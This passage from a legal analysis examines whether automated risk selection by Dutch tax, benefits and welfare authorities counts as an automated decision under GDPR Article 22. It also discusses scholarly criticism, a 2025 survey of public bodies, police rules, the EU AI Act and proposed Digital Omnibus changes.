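In the childcare case, the regulator had also treated a greater chance of a manual check as a disadvantage. This is compatible with its view that an ordinary check is not significant, because discrimination law forbids treating people worse without justification even if the harm is modest, while Article 22 applies only when the effect is serious. A selection rule can therefore be illegal discrimination without being an automated decision under Article 22.

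### The returns nobody checks

The data protection authority also considered tax returns that the software does not select. The tax authority turns these into assessments without human involvement. An assessment has legal effects because it creates a debt, so it is an automated decision under Article 22. Pels Rijcken thought this probably gave the selection itself a legal effect, since the software determines which returns are assessed without human involvement.

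The regulator treated the choice not to check a return separately from the assessment that follows. The choice is based on profiling, but it has no significant effect because the taxpayer gets the assessment they asked for. The assessment has a legal effect, but it is based on the figures on the return or other known facts, not on the profile. The general Dutch exception therefore covers the assessment, and ordinary administrative law provides enough protection. The assessment must still mention that the tax authority used risk selection.

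This works well for someone whose return is correct or too favourable. It is less convincing for someone who forgot a deduction and pays too much, because an official might have noticed the mistake. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens partly dealt with this elsewhere in its advice, where it said that authorities should not use automation only to protect themselves, and that their systems should also flag signs that people have made mistakes to their own disadvantage. An authority that searched only for underpaid tax would not follow this advice.

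### Criticism from Leiden

The cabinet adopted the regulator's conclusion in December 2024. It also used the advice to turn down parliament's request for an inventory of the government's profiling tools, on the grounds that Article 22 did not apply to them. Fatma Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden University, objected that nobody can know whether Article 22 applies without finding out how each score influences the officials who receive it.

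Çapkurt also criticised the five conditions. Preventing discrimination and informing people are duties under the GDPR, but they do not determine whether something is an automated decision. Article 22 also does not require officials to know how an algorithm works. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the test is how strongly the score determines what officials do. She argues that if a score alone determines whether an investigation takes place, the choice to investigate is probably an automated decision.

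The two approaches can give opposite results. The regulator's emphasis on knowledge would count against an official who knows nothing about the model, even one who examines every file thoroughly and often finds nothing wrong. Çapkurt's test would count against an official who understands the model perfectly but adds no real human judgment because they always do what it suggests. Her test fits the wording of Article 22 better, but the regulator's requirement is a sensible safeguard even if Article 22 does not demand it.

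Çapkurt applied her test to two systems. One was Amsterdam's welfare pilot, in which the model flagged 408 of 1,582 applications. Employees then used a six-question checklist to decide which applications needed further investigation, so she thinks the score alone probably did not determine the outcome.

She could not reach a conclusion about the childcare benefits model because the records were too poor. The accountancy firm PwC had found that its scores were used well beyond the monthly checks. The scores of 139 people had helped determine the assignment for a CAF anti-fraud team investigation, which casts doubt on the tax authority's statement that it never used the model to choose such cases. In joint projects with other authorities, the benefits office put forward 561 addresses as suspicious, 56 of them only because of a high score. The selection of those 56 is the most likely to count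 as automated decision-making, although some of the projects took place before the GDPR began to apply in 2018.

She also objects that Article 22 is not the only relevant law. Profiling can interfere with private life, which the European Convention on Human Rights allows only if the law provides a sufficiently precise basis. In 2017 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that tax inspectors had no such basis for using police photographs of number plates to check drivers' mileage records. The photographs covered a year of journeys, and the inspectors had used them to choose whom to examine by hand. An authority could therefore avoid Article 22 and still need a specific law. This seems right for systems that use intrusive data, but less so for a rule that compares two figures on a tax return.

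The regulator replied that it had written about a specific tax procedure, and that its conditions went beyond Article 22 because it had taken fundamental rights into account. Three other Dutch scholars, Zwenne, Van der Voorn and Zamani, saw merit in both readings but thought the case law more strongly supported treating selection itself as the decision when it affects someone significantly.

### What Dutch public bodies say they do

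In *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study for a network of Dutch public service bodies, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) examined whether the network's members met the regulator's conditions. They sent a questionnaire to 86 organisations, and 36 completed it. After a follow-up, 50 answered the basic question of whether they used automated risk selection. Of these, 22% said yes, 68% said no and 10% did not know.

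These figures are only a rough guide because the response was low. They also leave out municipalities, because only one replied to an appeal. This is a serious omission, since Rotterdam and Amsterdam built two of the best-known Dutch models.

The researchers also held group interviews with 11 organisations. Article 22 did not seem to apply to the tools as the organisations described them, but the researchers did not examine any of the tools in use. Some organisations were still trying to find out which tools they had. The organisations generally had not explicitly considered the risk of discrimination when developing and managing their tools. All of them carried out some kind of periodic review, though some reviews only checked whether the software worked technically.

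Drouen and colleagues report that, according to many of the organisations, being selected made no difference to how staff assessed a file. The experience of British visa officers and Dutch benefits officials is a reason to test this claim, for example by mixing unlabelled random cases with selected ones and comparing how staff treat the two groups. The researchers also could not rule out that older tools selected the same people repeatedly, which is one of the effects the regulator considers significant.

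### Police work and the AI Act

The GDPR does not cover police work against crime, but Article 11 of the EU's law enforcement directive similarly bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. Consent and contracts are not exceptions, so police need a law that authorises the decision and gives people at least the right to human intervention. As under the GDPR, officers can avoid the ban if they genuinely weigh other evidence before acting on a score.

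The EU's AI Act regulates the software whether or not its output counts as a decision. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of crime prediction, and otherwise applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that authorities use to assess people for benefits, asylum or law enforcement. Article 6 exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a "preparatory task" for a later assessment. An authority could easily describe most selection software as preparatory.

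But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A model that scores benefit claimants by their personal circumstances therefore remains high-risk even if an official makes every final decision. The exemption is more likely to cover tools that translate or organise documents. A tool that summarises asylum interviews is a harder case, because it may not profile anyone but can still leave out a fact on which the claim depends.

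The Act leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so the tax rules in the table above could be profiling under the GDPR without being AI under the Act. Its high-risk duties were due to start applying to these uses in August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### Proposals to loosen the rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut the cost of complying with EU digital rules. The proposal would have reworded the article's right as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

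The change would have made little difference to the Dutch dispute, because the three conditions would have stayed and public authorities do not usually select tax returns or benefit claims under a contract. A draft in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the change in early 2026.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The existing Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

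Britain has already gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced its version of Article 22 and kept the general ban only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Organisations may make other significant decisions automatically if they have a lawful basis for using the data, tell the person, and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". If a benefit payment stopped as soon as software flagged the claim, before a caseworker had looked at it, the decision to stop it would probably meet that definition. The claimant would then have a right to those safeguards, but the decision would not be unlawful merely because software had made it.
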